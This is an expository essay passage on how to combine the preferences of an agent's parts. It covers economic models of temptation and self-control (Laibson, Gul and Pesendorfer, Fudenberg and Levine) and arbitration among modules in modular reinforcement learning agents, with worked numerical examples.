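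Another drawback of averaging beliefs is that the result depends on whether we average before or after taking new evidence into account. Logarithmic pooling, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them, avoids this problem when all the parts receive the same evidence.

### Giving more weight to the better forecaster

Another approach keeps the Pareto condition and gives up fixed weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, imagines that Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will look green.

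A robot that gave them fixed, equal weights would cut the cake in half, and each would get 20. But both would prefer a robot that gave Alice all the cake if it looked red and Bob all of it if it looked green. Each expects

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

from this arrangement, which is really a bet. Critch proves that no fixed weights can achieve it.

The robot must instead use each owner's beliefs to judge how well an action serves that owner, and multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner had given to what the robot's sensors detected. If the weights start at one half and the cake looks red, Alice's becomes 0.45 and Bob's 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 13.5 and halving it scores 10, so the robot gives it all to Alice. If the owners had held the same beliefs, their weights would have stayed in the same proportion, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

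We could try this on the late riser. Suppose that his evening part expects each run to be pleasant with a probability of 0.8, while his morning part puts it at 0.2, and that the morning part starts with four times the weight. After three pleasant runs, the weights are

0.2 × 0.8³ = 0.1024 for the evening part

0.8 × 0.2³ = 0.0064 for the morning part

so the evening part now has sixteen times the weight of the other. This might look like a man who has learned that he enjoys running. But the rule does more than correct his forecasts, because it also makes him care less about what the morning part wants, including things that have nothing to do with running.

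Critch points out that we can still describe the robot as a single agent. It behaves as if either Alice's beliefs and aims were both correct or Bob's were, and it was using evidence to decide which. Critch admits that this is an unnatural way to mix facts with values. But he suggests that a person whose priorities shifted this way might feel that she was finding the answer to a moral question by observing the world.

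Critch's rule would also let the two men fight their duel, since each expects to gain by it. Whether that counts against the rule depends on why we wanted the Pareto condition. Critch has in mind people or nations who might otherwise each build their own machine, so it matters that both find the shared one attractive. The parts of one person have no such alternative, because they share one body. He also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which is harder to imagine of two parts that share a memory.

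### Work and play

Parts can agree about the facts and still differ in patience. Pitis models a man who chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 on the day, and the part of him that wants it has a *discount factor* of 0.5, meaning that it values anything half as much for each day's delay. Work is worth 0.3, but the part that wants it has a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two parts' values for some possible plans gives:

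| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

So he plays today and intends to start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the table will look the same, so he will put off work again. If he keeps doing this, he will always play, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that no choice of fixed weights solves the problem in general. The proof assumes that the whole meets Harsanyi's conditions and is *dynamically consistent*, meaning that what the man wants today for tomorrow is what he will still want tomorrow. If the work part likes two plans equally, the whole's choice between them depends only on the play part, so the whole has to discount the future at the play part's rate. By the same reasoning, if the play part likes two plans equally, the whole has to discount at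 the work part's rate. It can't do both unless the rates are the same. Programmers who add up the rewards of separate modules in an artificial agent face the same difficulty if the modules discount differently.

The whole can be consistent if its rewards depend on the past as well as on the present situation. Every day, the man multiplies each part's weight by that part's discount factor. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Starting work at once is now worth

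0.9 × 3 = 2.70

while playing for one more day and then working is worth

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68

so he goes to work, as he had planned. In this example he doesn't need to remember much, only how many days have passed. More generally, Pitis shows that it is enough to keep one extra number for each part.

The drawback is that he is bound forever by what he wanted on the first day. After 30 days, the weight of play relative to work has fallen to less than a forty-millionth of its original value. He will practically never play again, even if his tastes change. Pitis regards this as a strong reason not to insist on dynamic consistency over long periods.

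Pitis proposes a compromise called *historical discounting*, in which the man carries over most of his old weights each day but mixes in a little of what he wants now. Pitis tried this on a version of the example in which the man gradually comes to enjoy play only every tenth day. If the man carries nothing over, he plays for the first five days, and his plan is worth 2.635 by the standards of the first day. If he carries over 98 per cent, he plays once, works for 50 days and then plays every tenth day. That plan is worth 3.198, just below the 3.200 he would get by keeping his first resolution permanently.

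## Temptation and self-control: one self or two

The man who keeps putting off work until tomorrow has two parts that discount the future at different rates. Economists have also explained broken plans like his with an unusual discount formula, with a farsighted self that manages shortsighted ones, and with a single self whose preferences never change. Much of what people do fits all of these explanations, so finding observations that distinguish them takes some care.

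### Six today or ten tomorrow

Suppose a woman can have 6 units of something she enjoys on Tuesday or 10 units on Wednesday. On Monday she prefers to wait for the 10, but on Tuesday she takes the 6.

Ordinary discounting can't produce this reversal. With a single discount factor, δ, moving from Monday to Tuesday raises both values in the same proportion, and the larger one stays larger. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, the economist David Laibson adds a second factor, β, using a formula that Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had devised in 1968 to describe how generations care about one another:

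value now = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

Here u₀ is today's enjoyment, u₁ is tomorrow's, and so on. A β below 1 marks down everything that isn't immediate. Economists call this *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the woman's values are:

| When she is asked | 6 on Tuesday | 10 on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 3 | 5 |
| Tuesday | 6 | 5 |

Laibson treats a person like this as a series of selves, one for each period, who play a game. Each self controls only its own period and predicts what the later ones will do. Monday's self would pay to settle Tuesday's choice in advance, and Laibson suggests that many people do something similar by putting their money where they can't reach it quickly. At the end of 1994, American households held domestic assets worth $28.5 trillion, with over two thirds of it in assets that are hard to sell quickly, such as houses and pension funds.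 He acknowledges that people sometimes hold these assets for other reasons, such as high returns.

O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* compares a *naive* person, who expects her future selves to share her present preferences, with a *sophisticated* one, who knows that they won't. Sophistication helps with unpleasant tasks, because a naive person can put one off day after day, always sure that she will do it tomorrow. But it can do harm with pleasures. Suppose a woman who counts later pleasures at half their value has a bottle of wine that is worth 6 to her if she drinks it this week, 10 next week and 16 the week after. If she is naive, she compares 6 now with half of 16 and waits. A week later she compares 10 with 8 and drinks it. If she is sophisticated, she knows that she would drink it next week, so she compares 6 with half of 10 and drinks it now.

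### Bargaining with next Tuesday

The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that a person's successive selves can bargain over their disagreements. O'Donoghue and Rabin credit this idea especially to him and to Bill Watterson, who drew the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*.

The woman can't sign a contract with next Tuesday's self, but she can treat what she does today as a sign of what she will do next time. Suppose she will face the same choice next week and expects to repeat whatever she does now. On Tuesday the two policies are worth

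give in both times: 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 9

wait both times: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10

so she waits. She discounts as steeply as before, but now she has more at stake than one reward. The arrangement is fragile, because she can get out of it by finding a reason why today doesn't count, such as a birthday. It also doesn't need two parties. One person who predicts her behaviour from her own record could reason in the same way.

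Ainslie prefers a true hyperbola to Laibson's formula. In its simplest form, the hyperbola divides a reward by one plus the delay in days. It gives the same reversal for the 6 and the 10, which are worth 3 and 3.3 on Monday and 6 and 5 on Tuesday. The two formulas differ if the later reward is only 8. By Laibson's formula, the woman still prefers the 8 on Monday, by 4 to 3, and changes her mind only when she can have the 6 immediately. By the hyperbola, she prefers the 8 on Saturday, values the two equally on Sunday and already prefers the 6 on Monday.

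Ainslie's *"Eyes Open" Self Control* argues that true hyperbolas better explain how people resist a temptation while paying full attention to it. But the theory then no longer makes unique predictions. The woman has a reason to wait if she believes that one lapse will lead to many, but not if she expects to give in next week whatever she does today. Her preferences could be the same in both cases, so a forecaster would also have to know what she expects of herself.

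### The planner and the doers

In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) think that modelling a person as a series of selves leaves out his view of what he should do, which is different from his prediction of what he will do. Like Schelling, they hold that a change in preferences alone gives nobody a reason to restrain his later self. They imagine a man who orders too much whenever he sits down hungry in a restaurant full of good smells, but who would order the right amount if he phoned in his order at three in the afternoon. He has a reason to phone because he regards his hungry orders as mistakes.

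In Shefrin and Thaler's model, a person consists of one *planner* and a *doer* for each period. Each doer controls the spending in its own period and cares only about its own satisfaction. The planner cares about the satisfaction of all the doers but can't spend anything. If they have £30 to last three days, the first doer would spend all of it, while the planner might want each doer to spend £10. Like an employer whose staff have different aims, the planner can influence the doers, for example by restricting what they are allowed to do. Shefrin and Thaler's favourite example is the Christmas club, a savings scheme that for many years paid no interest. Someone who only wanted a return on her money would have used an ordinary savings account.

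Shefrin and Thaler compare the doers to drives, while the planner is a subagent. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) listed their planner-doer model among Thaler's contributions when it awarded him the economics prize.

### A long-run self that pays for control

In *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) divide the agent into a long-run self and a short-run self. Both have the same preferences about the present, but the short-run self ignores the future. In each period, the long-run self can exercise self-control by changing the short-run self's preferences before it acts, but this lowers the utility of both selves.

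In a simple version, the woman pays a cost of c for each unit of immediate enjoyment that she gives up. On Tuesday, taking the 6 is worth 6 to her long-run self, and waiting is worth

10 − 6c

so she waits if c is less than two thirds. On Monday neither reward is available yet, so the short-run self doesn't mind which one she chooses, and choosing the 10 costs nothing. If c is 1, she prefers the 10 on Monday and the 6 on Tuesday, as in Laibson's model. If c is 0.5, she waits on Tuesday too, but she ends up with only 7, so she would still have paid on Monday to remove the 6.

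Fudenberg and Levine prove that their game has the same solutions as a single-agent optimisation problem in which the agent subtracts the cost of self-control from the value of each option. They find the language of selves suggestive but say that the model could equally well describe one self whose behaviour results from two subsystems.

The model also implies that people's spending depends on where they keep their money. If the woman decides how much to withdraw from the bank before she reaches the shops, her short-run self can't spend the rest. She would therefore spend more of an unexpected £20 note than of an unexpected £20 in her account, and if a cash windfall is small enough, she would spend all of it.

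A weakness of this approach is that the modeller has to decide how long a period lasts. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, found that when the short-run self cares only about the current period, the model is too sensitive to the timing of decisions. Even adding periods in which the person can't do anything changes its predictions. They solved this by giving the short-run self a little foresight. They also added a mental resource whose level depends on how much self-control the person has used recently, which resembles the will-power that Holton compares to a muscle.

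### One self and a menu

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, do without the second self. Suppose that in the morning a woman chooses where to have lunch, and the only dishes are salad and cake. Her *commitment utility*, u, ranks the dishes as she would if each were the only one available. Her *temptation utility*, v, measures how tempting each one is. For her, salad has u = 10 and v = 1, and cake has u = 6 and v = 4. The value of a menu A is

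U(A) = max[u + v] − max v

where each maximum is the highest figure for any dish on the menu.

| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| Salad and cake | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Cake | 10 | 4 | 6 |

At lunch she eats the dish with the highest u + v. When both are on the menu, she chooses the salad, but resisting the cake lowers her utility by 4 − 1 = 3. She would therefore give up to 3 units of utility to have the cake taken off the menu, even though she won't eat it. If the cake had a temptation utility of 6, she would eat it, and the menu with both dishes would be worth only 6, the same as cake alone.

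Her preferences don't change between morning and lunchtime. In the morning she ranks menus, and at lunch she picks the best dish given what else is on the menu. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) apply this in a later paper, *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, to someone who has committed himself never to smoke again and then smokes when unexpectedly offered a packet. He can prefer to smoke when cigarettes are available and also prefer that none were available.

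The same formula reproduces the results of the dual-self model. Let the reward on Tuesday have u = 6 and v = 6c, and the reward on Wednesday u = 10 and v = 0. The value of being able to choose between them is then

max[6 + 6c, 10] − 6c

which is 7 when c is 0.5 and 6 when c is 1. In this example, a model with two selves and a model with one therefore lead to the same choices and the same willingness to pay for commitment.

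### Observations that separate the models

All of these models can produce the reversal between Monday and Tuesday, so observing it doesn't help us choose among them. Seeing people commit themselves in advance doesn't help either, since students who ask for binding deadlines and smokers who buy single packets when cartons are cheaper fit both Laibson's model and Gul and Pesendorfer's. Gul and Pesendorfer show that, with finitely many options and no uncertainty, their model can reproduce quasi-hyperbolic behaviour exactly by making temptation too strong to resist.

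They add that reversals are only indirect evidence for either model. If the woman could borrow freely against the 10 units she will get on Wednesday, she should choose them on both days and consume some early.

A more direct test is whether someone gains when salad is added to a menu of cake. According to Gul and Pesendorfer, this raises the menu's value from 6 to 7 because the woman can resist the cake. A quasi-hyperbolic person who would eat the cake anyway gains nothing. In 2002, Gul and Pesendorfer knew of no experiment that had tested this.

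Gul and Pesendorfer also look for evidence in people's savings. In Narayana Kocherlakota's example, quasi-hyperbolic households hold either only assets they can sell quickly or only assets they can't, because locking up part of their money doesn't restrain them as long as they can still get at the rest. Real households hold both kinds, such as bank accounts and houses. Gul and Pesendorfer count this in favour of their own model, in which locking up even part of the money reduces temptation. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people also keep money in the bank for emergencies, and the example leaves out illness and unemployment.

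The two models also differ on compulsory saving. Suppose a woman has £100, spends £60 and saves £40, and the government then makes her put £10 into a pension. She cuts her own saving to £30 and still spends £60. In the quasi-hyperbolic model she gains nothing, and she loses if the pension pays less interest than her savings account. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model she may gain, because the most she can be tempted to spend falls from £100 to £90. They cite a simulation of an economy of quasi-hyperbolic people in which at most 6 per cent would vote to introduce state pensions of this general kind. Real voters may support pensions for reasons unrelated to temptation, such as concern for the poor.

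Fudenberg and Levine's model differs from Gul and Pesendorfer's when resisting temptation gets harder the more of it there is. They were thinking of an experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin, in which people who were trying to remember a long number chose cake over fruit more often. Fudenberg and Levine take this to suggest that each additional unit of self-control costs more than the last. Suppose the cost is half the square of the temptation resisted. With the figures for salad and cake, the woman's options are worth

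salad: 10 − 3²/2 = 5.5

cake: 6

so she eats the cake. Now suppose that whichever dish she orders, there is only an even chance that the kitchen has any left. Her expected utility from each dish is halved, and so is the temptation, which makes the options worth

salad: 5 − 1.5²/2 ≈ 3.9

cake: 3

and she orders the salad. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model the cost of self-control would simply be halved along with everything else, so her choice would not depend on how likely she was to get the food.

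Gul and Pesendorfer also assume that only the most tempting dish on a menu matters, so combining two menus can't produce one that is worse than both. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that this rules out some plausible kinds of temptation. Suppose the woman craves cake on half of all days and crisps on the other half, and can't tell in the morning which kind of day it will be. Resisting a food she craves costs her 3. A menu of salad and cake is worth 8.5 on average, and so is a menu of salad and crisps. But a menu of all three is worth only 7, because she faces a temptation every day. Fudenberg and Levine's basic model can't represent her either, because it assumes that the long-run self knows what will tempt the short-run self.

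### Whose preferences count?

Suppose an employer removes cake from the staff canteen. According to Gul and Pesendorfer, this benefits an employee who always eats salad, because she no longer has to resist the cake. In the quasi-hyperbolic model, it makes no difference to her. The effect on someone who eats the cake every day is harder to judge. If he is a series of selves, his morning self gains from the removal and his lunchtime self loses, so we have to decide whose interests count.

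O'Donoghue and Rabin prefer the "long-run perspective", which is what a fully informed person would wish now about her future behaviour. They rely on it as little as possible and mostly compare outcomes that a person would rank the same way at every point in time. One could instead require a policy to benefit every self, but then Tuesday's self could block any arrangement to make the woman wait for the 10.

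Fudenberg and Levine think the long-run self's preferences are obviously the ones that should count, since she shares the short-run selves' tastes and also cares about the future. This is persuasive within their model, but only because they assume that the selves agree about the present. If the short-run self enjoyed cigarettes and the long-run self found them disgusting, it would be unclear whose preferences should count.

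Gul and Pesendorfer object to judging policies by a person's earlier preferences. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi had calculated that high cigarette taxes would make smokers better off. Gul and Pesendorfer reply that this is true only for the self in the first period, "an agent who is long dead", and that living smokers might vote against the tax. In their own model, a policy benefits people only if they would choose it, so a vote against a supposedly beneficial tax would be evidence that the model is wrong. A smoker might support the tax before temptation arises and oppose it when he wants a cigarette, and in the model both choices show what is better for him at the time.

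Gul and Pesendorfer's approach makes claims about welfare testable but leaves little room for mistaken choices. Shefrin and Thaler's hungry diner thinks he orders too much, so it seems odd to say he chose what was best for him. Gul and Pesendorfer could answer that it was the best he could do with the smells from the kitchen, and that he would have been better off ordering by telephone.

A policy can backfire even when we agree about whose preferences count. Fudenberg and Levine imagine a law that lets shops sell cigarettes only on the first day of each month. People who used to buy single packets to limit their smoking might buy enough for the whole month and then smoke more.

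### Two systems in the scanner

Fudenberg and Levine also think that a model with a short-run and a long-run self fits the structure of the brain better than one with a new self in each period. They cite *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards*, by McClure, Laibson and colleagues (2004). According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, 14 volunteers in a brain scanner chose between gift certificates worth $5 to $40, and could get a larger one by waiting two to six weeks.

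Parts of the limbic system, which is involved in emotion and reward, were more active when one of the options was immediate. Areas at the side of the prefrontal cortex and in the posterior parietal cortex were equally active whatever the delay. McClure and colleagues also found that these frontal and parietal areas were relatively more active when people chose to wait. They concluded that there are two systems, one that responds to immediate rewards and one that responds to rewards at any delay, roughly matching β and δ. *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007) later extended the findings to thirsty people choosing between small amounts of juice or water, with delays of minutes instead of weeks.

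But people usually find an immediate reward more attractive than a delayed one, so the limbic areas may have been responding to how attractive the reward was. In 2007 Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested this by repeatedly offering people either $20 immediately or a larger sum later. They used each person's choices to work out how much that person valued each delayed sum. Activity in the reward areas followed this value even when the money was months away. If these areas belonged to an especially impatient system, their activity should have fallen faster with delay than the person's valuation did, but the two fell together. Kable and Glimcher concluded that the brain has a single system for valuing immediate and delayed rewards.

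Their result is evidence against the idea that these areas respond only to immediate rewards. It doesn't show that the value has only one source, because a single signal could be the sum of several inputs, as u + v is a single number in Gul and Pesendorfer's model. Finding two systems wouldn't show that there are two selves either, because the 2004 experiment didn't test whether either system had beliefs or plans.

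### An agent that isn't a person

Some economists have taken research of this kind as a reason to replace the textbook rational agent with a realistic description of people and their brains. In *The Economic Agent*, the philosopher Don Ross argues that they have misunderstood what the agent was for. Economists in the 1870s thought of it as an aspect of a human being who sought pleasure, but by the middle of the twentieth century their successors had removed everything from the idea except consistent preferences. The agent was then only a "reference point for ascription of a utility function", which does not require one agent for each human body.

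Ross compares the agent to income, which economists define as the most a person could spend in a year without becoming poorer. Nobody is paid exactly that sum, but economists still use the concept. Physicists likewise keep the concept of a field rather than return to generalising about everyday objects such as rocks and tables.

Ross therefore holds that research on a modular brain need not change the concept of an agent. If a person's choices over a year don't fit one utility function, an economist can treat something else that has one as the agent, such as the person on a single day. Laibson's daily selves fit the definition, since each has its own utility function. The woman who chooses between menus fits it too, and in her case the agent is the whole person. Ross distinguishes work like Glimcher's, which he thinks is compatible with the standard concept, from a more reductionist kind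 of neuroeconomics that would replace agents with brain processes.

If Ross is right, neither McClure's two systems nor Kable and Glimcher's one could refute the economic concept of an agent. For the same reason, the concept doesn't determine how many agents to count in a person who wants to stop smoking. We have to decide that by comparing how well different descriptions predict what he does. The concept also doesn't determine whose preferences should matter when we tax his cigarettes, because something can have a utility function without having interests that a government ought to protect.

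## Artificial agents designed from competing modules

Someone who builds an agent can decide how many parts it has and read the program to check what each one does, whereas economists can only infer how many selves would explain what a person does. Researchers in artificial intelligence were building agents from multiple parts by the 1980s, and they often found the parts easier to write than the rule that combines them.

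### Builders and layers

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky describes a child stacking blocks. A part of the child's mind called Builder switches on other parts, which find a block, pick it up and put it on the tower. Minsky calls all these parts "agents", by which he means that each does something so simple that it needs no mind. Builder only switches other parts on and off, and it seems to know how to build a tower only if we count everything it controls as part of it.

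Minsky's parts also compete. Builder competes with Wrecker, which knocks towers down. Both depend on a part responsible for play, which competes with the parts responsible for eating and sleeping. If Builder and Wrecker stay in conflict for long, play weakens against its rivals, and the child goes off to eat.

In the same year, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a layered control system for robots. The lowest layer kept the robot from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. Each layer connected the robot's sensors to its motors and could work without the layers above it. A higher layer could override signals in a lower one, so the wiring determined which layer prevailed when they conflicted.

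These layers perform functions but need not have aims. If someone swapped the wires to the robot's left and right wheels, the lowest layer would keep steering it into walls. A module that learned from a penalty for each collision would eventually send the opposite signals. Such a module has an aim, at least in the minimal sense that its behavior depends on what brings it reward.

### Adding up the modules' values

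In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. In modular reinforcement learning, each module learns from its own reward, and an arbitrator picks one action for the whole agent.

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed a simple arbitrator. Each module estimates a *Q-value* for every action, which is the total reward it can expect if the agent takes that action now. The arbitrator adds up these values and picks the action a with the highest sum

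Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

where s is the agent's present situation.

Choosing the action with the highest total value across modules works better than letting each module recommend only its favourite action. Suppose one module of a cleaning robot gets a reward of 10 for cleaning the kitchen, and another gets 10 for cleaning the workshop. Sweeping the corridor between the two rooms is worth 6 to each module, because dirt from there ends up in both rooms. Sweeping the corridor has the highest total, 12, but neither module would recommend it.

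Now suppose the corridor is clean, the workshop is worth only 8, and the robot has enough charge left to clean one room. It can also wait for a minute, which uses no charge, but each minute's delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth. A common method, *Q-learning*, gives these values:

| Action | Kitchen module | Workshop module | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the kitchen | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Clean the workshop | 0 | 8 | 8 |
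| Wait | 9 | 7.2 | 16.2 |

With Q-learning, each module calculates the value of waiting as if the robot will next do whatever is best for that module. The kitchen module's 9 is therefore correct only if the robot cleans the kitchen next, and the workshop module's 7.2 only if it cleans the workshop next. The robot can't do both, but the arbitrator adds the two figures and the robot waits. A minute later the sums are the same, so it waits again and never cleans anything. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which builds on Russell and Zimdars's method, uses their phrase for this mistake, the "illusion of control".

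The remedy is to let the modules learn from what the robot actually does. A method known as *Sarsa* values waiting by the arbitrator's real next choice:

new Qᵢ(s, wait) = 0.9 × Qᵢ(s, the robot's actual next action)

While the robot keeps waiting, each module's value for waiting falls by a tenth at every update, if the new estimate fully replaces the old one. The sum falls from 16.2 to 14.6, 13.1, 11.8, 10.6 and then 9.6. Cleaning the kitchen now has the highest sum, so the robot soon does that. Once the modules have learned from this choice, waiting is worth 9 to the kitchen module and nothing to the workshop module. The robot then goes straight to the kitchen, which earns the highest total reward available. Russell and Zimdars show that, in general, modules that learn by Sarsa lead to the best policy for the agent as a whole, whereas Q-learning can lead to a worse one.

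The sums are correct because all the modules now predict the consequences of the same future behaviour, so their expected rewards add up to the expected total reward. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) relies on this for a robot that chooses where to act in a camera image. The robot keeps a separate map of values for each kind of reward, but behaves as if it had learned from the total. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) uses the same kind of division to help people understand why a program chose an action.

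So an agent of this kind really has parts that learn from different rewards, but once it has learned, a forecaster can predict its behaviour from one reward function, the sum of theirs. The division still matters to someone who wants to change the agent. In *Strategy Masking* (2025), separate values represent particular kinds of behaviour, and a user can make the agent ignore some of them when it chooses an action. If we masked the kitchen module, for example, the cleaning robot would go to the workshop. But the workshop module's value for waiting would still be 0, learned when the robot always went to the kitchen, when it should now be 7.2. The error is harmless here, but in general, values learned before masking may be wrong afterwards.

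### What each module can leave out

Designers also divide agents because small problems are easier to learn. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulated bunny that looks for food and avoids a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. The bunny, the food and the wolf can each be on any square, so a single learner has to deal with 25³ = 15,625 situations. If one module tracks only the bunny and the food, and another only the bunny and the wolf, each has to deal with just 625.

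Whether the bunny reaches the food depends on whether it has to run away from the wolf first. The food module has no information about the wolf, so it can learn only an average over all the places where the wolf might be. The argument that the modules' values add up correctly assumes that each module can predict what the whole agent will do, so a module that leaves out too much may give the arbitrator inaccurate values. Russell and Zimdars claim this kind of saving only in some cases.

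### A module that counts in tens

Adding values also assumes that the modules measure reward on the same scale. In an example from Simpkins (2017), *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, a bunny, a wolf and food are in a row from left to right. If the bunny moves right, it gets closer to the food but runs into the wolf.

| Move | Food module | Wolf module | Sum | Sum with the food module's values × 10 |
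|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Left | 0.62 | 0.95 | 1.57 | 7.15 |

The bunny first moves left and escapes. After we multiply the food module's rewards by ten, the bunny moves right and dies. (The published calculation has 0.72 in place of 0.62, apparently by mistake, but the bunny makes the same choices either way.) The multiplication doesn't change the food module's preferences, but it gives them more weight against the other module's.

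A single programmer can keep the modules' reward scales consistent, but two programmers who write modules separately may not. Simpkins and Isbell simulated such a mismatch by multiplying the wolf module's rewards by ten. They scored each step 1 if the bunny found food, 0 if it met the wolf and 0.5 otherwise. Bunnies that added up their modules' values settled at a lower average score than they had before the change.

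Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, used Arrow's theorem to show that no arbitrator can avoid every problem of this sort. Four of their five conditions resemble Arrow's: the arbitrator must work with any set of modules, follow them when they all prefer the same action, ignore third options when it compares two, and not let one module always determine the choice. The fifth is that multiplying one module's values by a positive number must not change the arbitrator's choice. If the agent has three or more actions, no arbitrator satisfies all five. Arrow's theorem is about rankings, whereas these modules report numbers, but the fifth condition prevents the arbitrator from using those numbers to compare how much is at stake for different modules.

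One solution is to drop the condition about multiplying and make the rewards comparable, which is reasonable if one designer writes all the rewards in a common unit, such as pounds. An arbitrator could instead rescale every module's values to run from 0 to 1, but then an action that would never be chosen can change the choice between two others, as the remote castle did with the cottages.

Bhat and colleagues think that modules with conflicting goals are more realistic than modules with a shared goal. They suggest that arbitration between conflicting modules should work like scheduling, with the programmer stating the trade-offs explicitly. Simpkins and Isbell developed this idea into a program called Arbi-Q, whose arbitrator learns from its own reward. The arbitrator chooses a module in each situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest value in that module. For example, the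 arbitrator learns to choose the wolf module when the wolf is next to the bunny. It never uses the modules' own values, so multiplying them by ten doesn't affect its choices, and the bunny's score did not fall in the experiment.

If we count the arbitrator as a module, it is a dictator, which the conditions rule out. Like a dictator within one person, it wrongs nobody, but whoever writes its reward has to decide how much food is worth how much danger. Designers can avoid that decision when they write only the separate modules. Simpkins and Isbell also admit that the best action may not be any module's favourite. For example, Arbi-Q could never have the cleaning robot sweep the corridor. They tested Arbi-Q only in their small world and with simple tables of values. *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Gupta, Anand and colleagues, addresses the same problem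 of misaligned scales for modules that use deep neural networks.

### Bids and specialists

Some newer designs let the modules compete more directly. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) deals with objectives that may appear or disappear while the agent is running. Each objective has its own selfish policy, and the policies bid for the right to act, bidding higher in more urgent situations. A delivery robot using such a system could add a bidder for each new parcel and remove that bidder after the delivery.

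An auction compares the modules' values indirectly, because the arbitrator compares their bids. Shabadi and Mallik assume that all the objectives belong to the same family, such as reaching particular places, which presumably makes their urgency easier to compare. If the robot also had to avoid frightening dogs, its designer would have to decide how high the bids for that objective should be.

Parts may need an arbitrator even if they have the same aim. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) is about agents that have to keep learning as their tasks change without losing what they learned before. A single learner may overwrite its old estimates with new ones, so designers sometimes keep several learners and either select one or combine them with weights. These learners can give different estimates of which action will bring the most reward, even if they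 share the same definition of reward, so the arbitrator has to judge which one to rely on.

### One learner for each need

Modules also seem to help an agent learn when its needs conflict. Dulberg and colleagues (2023), in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, simulated agents that had to keep several bodily variables close to their ideal levels. The variables ran down over time, and an agent could restore them by moving to places that supplied what it lacked. One kind of agent had a single learner, which received one reward reflecting all its needs. The modular kind had a separate learner for each need and an arbitrator that added up the learners' values.

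Success meant keeping the variables close to their ideal levels. The modular agents did this better when the environment changed, and coped better as the number of needs increased. They also needed less random exploration. A single learner that has found one good routine may never try anything else, so programmers usually make it take some actions at random. A modular agent that has just eaten may go looking for water because its thirst module now has the most to gain. On the way it comes across places it would not have visited for food, and the food module can learn from them too.

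These agents used Q-learning, so the illusion of control could have misled them. They evidently did well anyway, perhaps because an agent whose needs keep growing gains little by waiting.

The researchers tested the agents in simulated worlds of their own design and gave each module's reward the same form, so the agents did not face the problem of separately written modules with incompatible scales. The single learner's performance also depends on how its programmers set it up, including how much they make it explore. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that their findings may help explain why people have long described themselves as having several selves. The simulations show that separate learners can be useful to an animal with several needs, but finding out whether people have them would require evidence about how people's brains learn.

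The simulations also don't show that a modular agent has a different overall goal. Both kinds of agent had to keep the same variables in balance. The researchers had already decided what counted as success, so they could judge both kinds by one measure.

### Is one reward enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton propose that all the abilities we associate with intelligence could arise from maximising a single reward. For example, a squirrel whose only reward comes from relieving hunger has to recognise good nuts, crack them, bury some for the winter and remember where they are if it is to do well. It may also have to mislead other squirrels that are watching. On this view, a designer need not build a separate module for each ability, because the agent can develop them all by pursuing one aim.

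Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). They accept that maximising reward can produce intelligence but deny that the reward should always be a single number. They argue that animals respond to several kinds of reward, and that one number can't represent every way of balancing objectives. They also think that an advanced AI system that maximised a single number would pose an unacceptable risk of behaving unsafely or unethically, whereas one that kept its objectives separate could consider each of them when choosing.

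Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, writing on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, favour keeping objectives separate for similar reasons. They are interested in cautious rules for combining objectives. Suppose one plan scores 5 for safety and 5 for speed, and another scores 0 for safety and 11 for speed. The fast plan wins by 11 to 10 if we add the scores, but the balanced plan wins by 4.5 to 3.3 if we add their square roots. Both rules produce a single number, so part of the dispute is about how designers should combine objectives, and whether they should do it before or after the agent learns what its actions lead to.

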